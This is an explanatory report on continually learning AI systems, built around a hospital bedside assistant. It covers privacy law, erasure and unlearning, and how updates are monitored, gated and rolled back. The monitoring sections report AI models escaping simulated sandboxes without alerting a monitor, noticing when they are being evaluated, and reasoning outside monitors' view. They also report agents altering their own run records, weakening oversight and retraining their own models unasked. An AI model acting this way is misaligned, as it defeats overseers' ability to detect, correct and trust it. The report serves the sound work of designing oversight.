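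Voices and faces can also identify people who never give their names. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of health data, and of biometric data used to identify someone, unless an exception applies. Ordinary video counts as biometric data only when someone processes it to identify people, but video from a ward usually reveals something about health anyway. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) cites a court ruling that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive.

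One safeguard is to learn only from people who have agreed. But if the assistant recognises those people by voice, it has to compare every voice it hears with its stored voiceprints, including the voices of visitors who have not agreed. If nurses instead tapped a badge before making a correction, the assistant could confirm their identity without checking visitors' voices.

Bystanders may also find it hard to use their rights. Under Article 11, an organisation that doesn't need to identify people doesn't have to collect extra information just to identify them, and the right to erasure then applies only if the person supplies the identifying information. A visitor could say she was in room 12 at three o'clock on Tuesday, which is enough to find a video clip but not to trace the clip's effect on the model's weights.

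### Legal basis and purpose under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs one of six legal bases, which include consent, a task in the public interest and the organisation's "legitimate interests". Health data also needs an exception under Article 9. One such exception covers care by professionals bound by secrecy. It fits an assistant that monitors a patient, but fits much less well when a manufacturer uses the patient's voice to improve a product for other hospitals.

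That second use is also subject to purpose limitation, which forbids further processing incompatible with the purpose for which the data were collected. Unless the person consents or a specific law permits the new use, Article 6(4) requires the organisation to consider the link between the original and new purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences and the safeguards. Keeping a note of this patient's oxygen target easily passes this test, but training a shared speech model might not.

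Consent would be a clearer legal basis, but it must be freely given, and a patient who depends on the hospital may feel unable to refuse. If a hospital required patients to consent to training before it would monitor them, it would have trouble showing that they consented freely. Patients can also withdraw consent at any time. The hospital can then no longer rely on consent to use their data again, though withdrawal does not make earlier training unlawful.

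AI companies often rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis for using personal data. Under the three steps the EDPB describes, a company must identify a lawful and specific interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and show that people's interests and rights do not outweigh it. For a model that adapts to its users, regulators may ask whether people knew they were supplying data for that purpose, and whether the adaptation affects only the user's own service or everyone's. Notes kept for a single user are therefore easier to justify than updates to shared weights. Public authorities can't use this basis for their official tasks, which rules it out for much of what a public hospital does.

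The board also suggests waiting a reasonable time between collecting training data and using it, so that people can object first. A loop as fast as Cursor's leaves hardly any time for objections, and because it relies on fresh reactions, a delay of several weeks would remove much of its advantage.

EU governments want to make AI training easier to justify. On 21 October 2026, they agreed a negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. It includes a new Article 88bis that would name legitimate interests as a possible basis for developing and operating AI, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The governments had previously opposed such a clause, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April. The change is not yet law. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects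 Parliament to settle its own position in February.

The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* that the clause would typically let companies' profits override people's rights. That may overstate the effect, because the clause still refers to the existing legal basis and its balancing test, and Rudl notes that people would keep a right to object. However, ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls that right largely theoretical once the data is in a trained model. EU governments also want to allow some training on sensitive data, with new safeguards, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

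### Emotions and sensitive categories

The EU's AI Act limits what a system may infer from voices and faces, even when there is a legal basis for processing them. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a German regulator's guide, says the ban covers only inferences from biometric data and does not cover physical states such as fatigue or illness. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists pain as another such state and says a call centre may still track customers' emotions by voice.

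The bedside assistant could therefore learn to recognise that a patient is in pain. Learning from the irritation in a nurse's voice is more doubtful, because the nurse is at work. The manufacturer could argue that fewer false alarms make patients safer, but a "false reading" button would provide better feedback without guessing the nurse's mood. It is unclear whether the ban would apply to a speech model that was not designed to infer emotions but came to rely on irritation after training on which alarms nurses silenced.

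The Act also bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so a manufacturer can label its test recordings to check that an update works equally well across ethnic groups. But an assistant that guessed each patient's race from the camera to choose an adapter would risk breaking the law.

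### Rules in the United States and China

The United States has no general federal data protection law like the GDPR. Illinois has one of the strictest state laws on biometrics. Since 2008, it has required companies to get a written release before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, and people can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The law excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting, but the exclusion does not mention visitors.

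Whether such laws protect bystanders depends on what the software computes. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who had never used Facebook sued because it had analysed his face in friends' photographs. A federal appeals court rejected his claim under the Illinois law because the "face signatures" Facebook computed could not identify him. By the same reasoning, the vectors that a multimodal model computes for every face might fall outside the law, unless someone could use them for recognition. Texas went further in 2025 and exempted AI training from its biometric law unless the system is used to identify particular people.

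The Federal Trade Commission strengthened its COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule now expressly covers voiceprints and facial templates, and it forbids companies from keeping children's data indefinitely. The Commission also said that a company needs separate parental consent to disclose children's data to others for AI training.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require consent for training on personal information, unless another legal ground applies. They also forbid providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping inputs that identify users. A 2024 technical standard asks providers to let users opt out of training on their inputs, with the setting no more than four clicks from the main screen. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules for AI companions, under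 which providers would need separate consent to train on users' conversations. China's personal information law also gives bystanders some protection, since operators may use images from cameras installed in public places only for public security, unless the person separately consents to another use.

### What voice assistants and camera glasses keep

The published terms of consumer products differ mainly in their defaults. Apple said in January 2025 that it kept no audio from its assistant Siri unless the user had agreed to help improve Siri. OpenAI's 2025 settings for ChatGPT likewise excluded audio and video clips from training unless the user chose to share them. Transcripts, however, followed the user's general training setting, and a transcript still contains a bystander's words, though not the sound of their voice.

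Amazon and Meta moved the opposite way in 2025. In March, Amazon withdrew an option that let some Echo speakers process requests without sending recordings to its servers, though users could still choose not to have recordings saved. In April, Meta told owners of its Ray-Ban camera glasses that they could no longer opt out of having voice recordings stored. Meta could keep the recordings for up to a year to improve its products, but owners could delete them. Meta said it did not train on photos and videos unless owners shared them with its AI or cloud services.

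Only the owner of the device has these controls. A passerby recorded by camera glasses has no account or settings page, and usually has no way of knowing that the recording exists.

### Erasure at each level of learning

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data erased in several situations, for example when they withdraw consent and no other legal basis remains, or when the processing was unlawful. The right has exceptions, including for some legal duties and public health purposes. The organisation normally has one month to respond to a request.

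How the right to erasure applies to a trained model depends on whether its weights contain personal data. The EDPB concludes that training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that regulators must judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. A model tuned on someone's recordings to imitate their voice can't be anonymous. An adapter that learns to understand one patient's slurred speech has a different aim, but it is similar enough to the voice model that a hospital should treat it as that patient's data.

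| Where the learning is | How to erase it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Current context | End the session | Logs and summaries |
| Stored notes or recordings | Delete the entries | Backups, and notes the system derived from them |
| Personal adapter | Delete the adapter | Anything a shared model learned from the same data |
| Shared weights | Retrain without the data, or approximate removal | Possibly traces that nobody can locate |

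Deletion can fail even in simple cases. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government charges over its Alexa assistant, including a claim that it kept transcripts of children's speech after parents asked for them to be deleted. This mistake is easier to make when an assistant summarises its notes overnight, because the summary may repeat what the patient asked it to forget. The software needs to record which notes each summary came from.

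Regulators' erasure powers can extend to shared weights. The EDPB says they may order the erasure of part of a dataset, all of it or the model itself, if that is proportionate. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete models it had built from users' pictures. When deletion is technically difficult, China's personal information law requires the organisation to stop all processing except storage and security measures. If a shared model's weights counted as personal information, the organisation could have to stop running the model.

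### Removing something learned on day 3 of 30

Suppose the manufacturer updates a shared speech model once a day for 30 days. Let Dₜ be the data for day t, and let U be the update rule, so that

θₜ = U(θₜ₋₁, Dₜ)

A patient whose recording x was in the data for day 3 asks for it to be removed. Exact removal means producing the model that training would have produced without x. The manufacturer has to return to θ₂ and repeat the updates for days 3 to 30 without x, which is 28 of the 30 updates.

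A system can't erase a recording x just by subtracting the change x caused on day 3, because every later update started from weights that x had already altered. For example, a model might have a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards a target at each update. On day 3, x has a target of 4 and moves the weight to 2. On day 4, another recording has a target of 0 and moves the weight to 1. Subtracting the day 3 change of 2 would leave −1, but without x the weight would have stayed at 0.

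Several requests can share one rerun. If ten patients ask in the same month, the manufacturer needs to rerun training only once, from the day before the earliest of their recordings. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes reducing the retraining further by dividing the data among separately trained models. If ten adapters each learned from a tenth of the patients, removing x would mean repeating 28 days of training for one adapter, about as much work as 2.8 days for all ten, but each adapter would have learned from less data.

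When a system learns from live use, even a full rerun of training without a recording may not completely erase that recording's influence. After day 3, nurses were reacting to a model that had learned from recording x, and their reactions became training data. The rerun removes x but keeps those reactions. To remove x's influence on them as well, the manufacturer would have to discard all the later reactions or find out how the nurses would have reacted to a model trained without x, which they never used.

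A rerun also requires a checkpoint from day 2 and all the remaining data since then. A company that deletes recordings after a week, as a privacy regulator might prefer, can no longer do the rerun. Its only exact option is to go back to θ₂ and lose four weeks of learning.

### Whether unlearned content can return

Approximate unlearning tries to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished weights. One common approach minimises

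L = L_keep − λL_forget

where L_keep is the error on data the model should retain, L_forget the error on the data to remove, and λ the balance between them. The model becomes worse at reproducing the unwanted content, but that doesn't prove the content has gone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares such changes to brain surgery, and tests support its caution.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tried to recover facts that several methods had supposedly removed. They restored 88% of the models' original accuracy without showing them those facts again. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that when unlearning also aimed to preserve a model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After quantization, a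 routine step that compresses models to run on smaller hardware, they kept 83%.

Both experiments used text, so they don't show how well a system would forget a face or a voice. But they are strong evidence that a model can stop repeating something it still retains. A system that keeps learning also needs to be tested more than once, because later updates might bring the content back. The EDPB mentions unlearning as a possible safeguard, but a hospital could not rely on it to promise patients complete erasure.

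### Replay and data minimisation

The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Replay depends on old examples, so it gives engineers a reason to keep some data indefinitely. Ahrens (2025) notes in *Methods for Downstream Continual Learning with Foundation Models* that full retraining requires all past data and can directly conflict with privacy law.

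A company could argue that it needs a small replay store to keep the system safe. That argument is reasonable for a few hundred recordings of emergencies but weak for every conversation on a ward. The company could also keep recordings only from patients who agree to it, but those patients may not be typical. Someone who has just had a stroke may be unable to consent, and a store without recordings of stroke patients would do nothing to stop the model from losing accuracy on their speech.

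Ahrens replays stored multimodal features instead of the original images and text, and adds noise to make better use of the features. Storing features makes casual snooping harder, but data protection law may apply to them, since the EDPB notes that encoded information can still relate to a person.

Generated replay trains a second model to imitate the old data and then deletes the originals. The generator may memorise some of the data instead of only imitating it. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) recovered more than a thousand training images from image generators, including photographs of individual people. If the generator has memorised someone's data, an erasure request would concern both models. Synthetic recordings work best for sounds where the individual doesn't matter, such as alarm tones, and worst for unusual voices, which a generator may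 copy too closely or leave out.

On-device learning keeps both the data and the updated weights on the user's equipment. The manufacturer never receives the recordings, and resetting the device can erase everything. The device still records bystanders, and the hospital that runs it remains responsible for how the data is used. The device also needs enough memory for training, and patients elsewhere don't benefit from what it learns.

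Federated learning tries to share the benefits without sharing the recordings. Each device or hospital k trains on its own nₖ examples and sends only its change in weights, Δₖ, to a server, which updates the shared model by

θ ← θ + Σₖ (nₖ/n)Δₖ

where n is the total number of examples. The updates can still reveal personal data. In the simple layer described earlier, one training step on an input x changes the weights by −ηδxᵀ, so every row of the update is a multiple of x itself. Averaging over many examples blurs this but doesn't always hide it.

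Engineers can encrypt the hospitals' updates so that the server can read only their sum. This protects patients' data from the server but makes erasure harder, because nobody can tell which part of the sum came from which hospital. Rerunning the training would require every hospital to take part again with its old data.

Differential privacy addresses both problems by adding random noise during training. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible trained models, the training procedure A must satisfy

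P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(A(D′) ∈ S)

If ε is 0.1, one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so there is little to erase. Researchers who train large models this way often accept a looser version of the guarantee with an ε as high as 8, which raises that limit to almost 3,000 times as likely. Stronger protection requires more noise, which hides whatever is distinctive about one person, including the rare ways of speaking that a speech model most needs to learn.

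The bedside assistant would be safer if it kept what it learns about a patient in notes and a personal adapter, and if both were deleted once the patient has left and no duty to keep records applies. The shared speech model could learn from volunteers, including people with impaired speech, who let the manufacturer keep their recordings for replay. If a volunteer withdrew, the manufacturer would still have the data it needed to rerun the training without that person's recordings.

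## How changes are monitored, stopped and reversed

If an update makes the bedside assistant worse at understanding stroke patients, someone has to notice the fault, keep it from doing more harm and restore a version that worked. Output monitoring checks what a system says and does while it is running. Monitoring across updates compares versions of the system on the same tests. Internal monitoring examines activity inside the model, which may reveal a problem that doesn't show in what it says.

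These methods catch different faults. A check on outputs can stop the assistant from telling a patient to take off an oxygen mask, but a drop from 99% to 98% in how often it calls a nurse in emergencies won't be visible in any single conversation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automatic safeguards or human review, but warns that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood. Goemans and colleagues suggest monitoring after release to limit unsafe drift, though they add that much depends on how developers implement continual learning.

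GPT-Live provides evidence about monitoring live speech. The research on internal monitoring mostly concerns text models that do not learn in use.

### Live checks in GPT-Live

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on both the user's input and the model's output during a conversation. If they detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer the reply or cut it off, play a safety message aloud, or show sources of support on the screen. In higher-risk cases, it can end the conversation. For biological and chemical risks, automated monitors can also degrade the service for people who repeatedly abuse it.

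When GPT-Live passes work to a background model, that model's own safeguards apply. Replacing the background model can therefore change the safety of spoken answers as well as their quality.

The published scores measure how safely the voice models reply, not how well the live checks work. OpenAI built one test around cases that the older Advanced Voice Mode (AVM) had not handled ideally, using recordings from people who had agreed to share them. It built the other by turning written test cases into synthetic speech. Higher scores are better, and 1 is the maximum.

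| Category | AVM, real recordings | GPT-Live-1, real recordings | AVM, synthetic speech | GPT-Live-1, synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
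| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

GPT-Live-1 mini, the default model for free users, improved from 0.60 to 0.94 on illicit behaviour in real recordings but stayed at 0.78 on emotional reliance. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so these scores don't measure how often GPT-Live gives unsafe answers in everyday use.

The two tests gave different results for emotional reliance, in which a user comes to depend emotionally on the assistant. GPT-Live-1 did much better than its predecessor on synthetic speech but somewhat worse on real recordings. OpenAI explains that real conversations often have longer histories, more ambiguous context and users who keep trying to steer the model. Testing only with synthetic speech would have shown an improvement in every category.

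OpenAI also had the models tested without the live safeguards by red-teamers, people who try to make a system misbehave. This is a sensible way to examine the models' own training, but the card includes no figures for how often the live checks catch an unsafe answer, how often they interrupt a safe one, or how long they take.

### Delay against accuracy

A text service can finish an answer and check it before anyone reads it, but a voice system has to start speaking much sooner. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives an average response time of 320 milliseconds for audio, about as fast as a person in conversation. People speak about 2.5 words a second, so holding the audio back to check one more word would add 0.4 seconds, more than doubling the delay, and waiting for a ten-word sentence would take four seconds.

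Those extra words can change whether a reply is judged safe. "You can take another dose" is dangerous advice on its own, but it may be safe if followed by "after six o'clock tonight". The following invented example compares a check that decides at once with one that waits for two more seconds of speech, using 100,000 replies, of which 100 are unsafe.

| | Immediate check | Check after two seconds |
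|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies stopped | 80 | 95 |
| Safe replies stopped by mistake | 999 (1%) | 100 (0.1%) |
| Share of stops that were justified | 7% | 49% |

The immediate check stops about 12 safe replies for every unsafe one. A developer could instead let the audio play and run the slower check two seconds behind it, but a patient would then hear about five words of an unsafe reply before it stopped. Matching the action to the strength of the evidence also helps. A quick, uncertain check might only steer the reply, with little inconvenience to the user, while the system waits for a more reliable check before it ends a call.

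A full-duplex system may have to check its speech many times a second. At five checks a second, a ten-minute call involves 3,000 checks, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check would produce about three false alarms per call. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove many of these but delay the response by 0.4 seconds.

Checks on speech also can't catch a harmful failure to speak. If the bedside assistant has learned not to call a nurse, there is no speech to check, so the hospital needs a separate alarm rule that uses the sensor data directly.

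### Release gates

A release gate is a set of tests that an updated model must pass before it reaches users. Its results depend heavily on which earlier version the developer uses for comparison. At one update every five hours, the pace of Cursor's loop, a model changes 144 times in 30 days. Suppose each update lowers a safety score by 0.2 points, and the gate allows a fall of 0.5. If s(n) is the score after n updates, a gate that compares each version with the one before it requires

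s(n−1) − s(n) ≤ 0.5

Every update passes, and by the end of the month the score has fallen by 28.8 points. A gate that compares each version with the approved baseline requires

s(0) − s(n) ≤ 0.5

and blocks the third update, because the total fall has reached 0.6 points. Engineers can still use the comparison with the previous version to look for the cause of a fault, but it should not decide whether an update is safe to release.

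This example assumes that the gate measures each score exactly. In practice, the score comes from a limited number of test items, so it varies by chance. To detect a fall in correct refusals from p₁ = 99% to p₂ = 98%, a developer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 2,300

test items for each version. The 1.96 sets a significance level of 5%, which means that the test reports a difference 5% of the time when none exists. The 0.84 sets a power of 80%, the chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With only 200 items, the test would miss the fall nearly nine times in ten. Detecting a fall of 0.2 points from 99% would take about 43,000 items per version, so a gate could hardly catch such small steps one at a time.

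Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Even if the model's refusal rate never changed, 144 tests at the 5% level would give about seven, roughly half of them apparent falls in the rate. A stricter significance level could keep the chance of any false alarm during the month below 5%, but each version would then need about 5,800 test items.

Testing both versions on the same items can greatly reduce the number of items needed, because only those on which the versions differ show the effect of the change. If an update breaks some correct refusals and fixes no incorrect answers, about 800 items are enough to detect the one-point fall. The reduction is smaller when an update makes many correct answers wrong and many wrong answers correct.

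Testing a voice system also takes time. If 2,300 spoken requests last ten seconds each, playing them one after another takes 6.4 hours, longer than the whole update cycle. Testing ten copies of the system in parallel would take under 40 minutes.

A developer must also decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI notes that GPT-Live-1's fall on emotional reliance was not statistically significant. If each reply was graded pass or fail, and OpenAI compared the two pass rates with a standard significance test, this implies that the test used fewer than about 270 recordings per model. With so few recordings, a developer can't tell a real fall of six points from chance.

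A cautious gate would therefore require evidence that the new version is no more than, say, 0.5 percentage points worse than the baseline. If both versions' true score is 99%, this takes about 4,900 items, and the gate would still block one harmless update in five. That much testing and delay is reasonable for a bedside alarm, but might be too much for a coding company that releases several versions a day.

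### How systems are becoming harder to monitor

A release gate can mislead if a model behaves better in tests than in use, and a live monitor can fail if the model hides what it is doing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported that many of the properties that support monitorability were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

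Developers often use one language model to monitor another by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. Written reasoning is less useful for monitoring if the model can do difficult work without it. ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on research into this problem, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier could solve only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

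In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model from an unnamed developer did so in 32%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

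In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This makes good results at a release gate less reassuring, though it does not prove that the model behaved differently as a result. Developers should therefore compare gate results with samples of ordinary use, where the model has fewer signs of a test.

These experiments involved agents rather than live conversation, and the models did not learn between runs. A fast voice model probably gives a monitor even less to read, because it has little time to write out its reasoning before it speaks. According to ifeng, AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

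### Monitors of internal activity

The simplest internal monitor is a linear probe, like those of Cao and colleagues. It turns an activation a, one layer's list of numbers for a token, into a score

w · a + b

and raises an alarm if the score passes a limit. The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples. The calculation takes a few thousand multiplications, compared with billions for the model itself, so it can easily run within a live deadline.

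*Loss of oversight*, an AISI report from May 2026, reported that linear probes were beginning to enter production, but that more advanced techniques were not yet mature enough for broad safety-critical use. *Rogue AI agents* reports that OpenAI has since gone further, using classifiers that inspect internal activity at every token the model produces and escalate concerning signals for deeper investigation.

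A probe detects only the kind of thing its training examples contained. A description in words could reveal something that nobody thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together to produce such descriptions. A verbaliser V describes an activation in text, and a reconstructor R tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the distance

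‖a − R(V(a))‖

so the text has to carry information about a. Nothing in this training explicitly rewards the text for being a faithful explanation. Even so, the descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases in which the model believed it was in an evaluation but did not say so.

Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). The team sees a growing need for such monitors because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic builds these tools and knows them well, so other companies should be cautious about relying on them alone.

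Speed also limits the verbaliser's live use. It starts as a copy of the model it describes, so a 100-token description takes about as much computation as 100 tokens of the model's own output. A voice system might use it on a sample of conversations, or only after a probe raises an alarm.

A learning system poses another problem, because an update may change what its activations mean. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) offers mildly encouraging evidence from activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers trained the oracles on original models and then used them on fine-tuned versions of those models. When the fine-tuned models concealed a secret word, the oracles recovered it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best alternative method.

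Cao and colleagues' probes also kept working after fine-tuning, so a monitor could raise an alert whenever a probe detects a harmful request and the model complies anyway.

Engineers can also inspect the update itself. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately given to models. The effects of ordinary updates may be more diffuse and harder to find.

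A hospital may not be able to use any of these methods. *Rogue AI agents* points out that customers of a closed model can see its outputs and logs but generally not its activations, so they have to trust the provider to monitor the activations.

### Drift bounds

Monitoring helps only if a person or an automated system acts on the results. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limits on drift, update logs and a separation between parts of the system that learn and parts that stay stable, though it acknowledges that none is fully developed. Developers can also add circuit breakers and rollback, which are familiar from other software.

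A drift bound requires a new evaluation when the system moves too far from its tested behaviour. The bound relies on the measurements capturing harmful change and on the tested behaviour still being the right standard. If the hospital adopts a new guideline on oxygen levels, the assistant must depart from its tested behaviour to be correct, and the bound will trigger even though nothing is wrong.

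The hospital then needs a new baseline, but each new baseline lets the score fall further. If the manufacturer resets the baseline every month and allows a fall of 0.5 points each time, the assistant can lose 6 points in a year without crossing the bound. A minimum score that stays the same through every reset would prevent this.

Drift bounds also work poorly when each assistant learns separately. Testing 1,000 assistants once at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms. The manufacturer would have to run 2.3 million test items to detect a one-point fall in each assistant with the power described above, even if it already knew the baseline result.

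### Update logs

An update log records the version an update started from, the data and settings it used, its test results and who approved it. If one of 144 updates introduced a lasting fault, engineers can use the log and a saved checkpoint from each update to find the cause in at most eight tests. They test the middle version, rule out half of the updates and repeat with the rest.

The method assumes that one update caused the fault, so it fails if each of the 144 updates took away 0.2 points. It also requires storing 144 checkpoints, which take about 2.6 terabytes for a 9-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per weight, or 26 gigabytes if only a 90-million-weight adapter changes.

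Even with a complete log, reviewers may not be able to tell what a model learned. If a system learns by storing notes, they can read each change directly, but a list of training examples does not show how those examples altered the weights. For example, the number sequences that passed misalignment from one model to another would have looked harmless in any log.

The system must also be unable to edit its own log. According to ifeng, OpenAI reported that agents running on GPT-6 Astra had tried to alter their own run records and weaken the monitoring of internal workloads. The agents' written reasoning remained transparent during these attempts, which made them easier to see. A safer design lets the system add log entries but not change or delete them. Since patients may have a right to erasure, the log should refer to their recordings by a code, and the recordings should be kept in a separate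 store where the hospital can delete them.

An investigator may also need to check where a disputed recording came from. Since 31 July 2026, OpenAI has watermarked supported GPT-Live audio, and its verification tool can detect the watermark. The log would still help identify which version of the system produced the recording.

### Separating fixed and learning parts

The Initiative's proposal to separate stable components from learning components relies on the stable ones being able to keep the system safe by themselves. They may not be able to if they depend on information from the learning components.

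Suppose a fixed rule in the bedside assistant calls a nurse when a learning speech encoder scores the urgency of a patient's speech above 0.7. If an update to the encoder lowers the score for the same cry for help from 0.8 to 0.6, the rule no longer calls the nurse, even though no one has changed the rule. A rule that reads the oxygen sensor directly avoids this problem, but it also needs its own way to reach the nurse, because a learning component that controls the only pager could still block the call.

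Keeping a component fixed also preserves its mistakes. If the oxygen rule uses the wrong limit, learning cannot correct it, so someone has to change it by hand.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that stops learning, or the system itself, when a measurement crosses a limit. Pausing learning prevents further drift but does not undo what the system has already learned. Switching the system off stops the faulty behavior but also stops its useful functions.

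A circuit breaker needs a safe state to fall back to. Ending a call is usually safe for a chatbot, but a bedside assistant that stops watching a patient may cause the harm it was meant to prevent. It could fall back to a simple sensor alarm if staff know about the change and can handle the extra alarms. If thousands of beds share one model, they would all switch to the alarm at once.

The breaker also has to detect the problem in time. If a bad update raises the share of missed emergencies from 0.3% to 5% in a hospital with ten emergencies a day, the assistant will miss about one every two days. A breaker set to trip after three misses would then take about six days, during which 28 more updates may arrive. Setting it to trip after one miss would shorten this to about two days, but it would also trip about once every 33 days when nothing has changed. These estimates assume that staff discover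 and report every miss.

Faster measurements, such as the number of calls per bed, show a change sooner but are easier to misread. Calls may fall because the assistant is failing to make calls it should make, or because the ward has fewer sick patients. Someone who understood the rule could also trigger it deliberately, for example by making repeated false reports to disable the assistant.

### Rollback

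Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state. This helps only if the earlier state was better and still suits current conditions, and if engineers saved all of it. To make rollback fast, they can keep the old version loaded beside the current one, which takes another 18 gigabytes of memory for a 9-billion-parameter model.

Rollback can bring back an old fault or remove a correction that patients still need. Suppose update 12 stopped the assistant from treating a loose sensor as an emergency, and update 31 taught it that the hospital had withdrawn a certain dose. Update 40 then made it miss some falls at night, but staff discover this only after update 90.

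| Return to version | Night-time falls | Withdrawn dose | Loose sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | Fault removed | Correction kept | Repair kept |
| 30 | Fault removed | Correction lost | Repair kept |
| 0 (the approved baseline) | Fault removed | Correction lost | Old fault returns |

Version 39 looks like the best one to restore, but restoring it discards 51 updates, or almost 11 days of learning, and someone has to check that none of them were important. If the manufacturer saved only every thirtieth version, the hospital would have to restore version 30 and enter the dose correction again. The last fully approved version has the strongest pre-release evidence but could be the most dangerous choice for a patient who needs the later corrections.

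Engineers also have to restore the parts of the state that belong together. If they return the weights to version 39 but leave the notes alone, the assistant may read a note from version 60 that a patient's alarms are "usually nothing". But restoring the notes too would erase oxygen targets that nurses entered last week. Software could keep notes that staff have confirmed and set aside those the faulty version wrote by itself, if the log distinguishes them.

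After a rollback, the data that caused the fault may still be in the training queue. Unless engineers remove it or change the learning rule, the restored system can learn the same fault again within a few cycles. An unlearning method could in principle repair the current version without discarding later updates, but most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

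Rollback changes only the system. It can't undo a missed fall, and nurses who have got used to a quieter assistant may need time to respond to its alarms as they did before.

### Who may authorise an update

Each of these controls depends on who can change it. An engineer who can both train a model and lower the gate's pass mark can release almost anything, and so can software with the same permissions. In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported that AI agents doing routine maintenance sometimes retrained the models they ran on without being told to.

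A manufacturer can reduce this risk by blocking the training system's access to the live service. The training system would submit a checkpoint to a separate testing system, which signs the results, and the release software would accept only a checkpoint with a valid signature. This fails if one person or agent holds the passwords to all three systems.

Requiring a person to approve every update would be slow and might add little safety. At 15 minutes each, 144 updates would take 36 hours a month, and a reviewer who had approved the first hundred might stop reading carefully. It makes more sense for people to approve the data sources, the learning goal, the tests and the limits, and for software to release routine updates that stay within them. For the bedside assistant, the division might look like this:

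| Decision | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| Set one patient's oxygen target | Staff whose identity the system has confirmed |
| Release a routine update to the shared model | Release software, within approved limits |
| Change the learning goal, tests or limits | The manufacturer's safety staff, and the regulator where the law requires it |
| Delay an update on a ward | The hospital |
| Pause learning or switch to the simple alarm | Any nurse on the ward |
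| Resume after a stop | The hospital and the manufacturer together |

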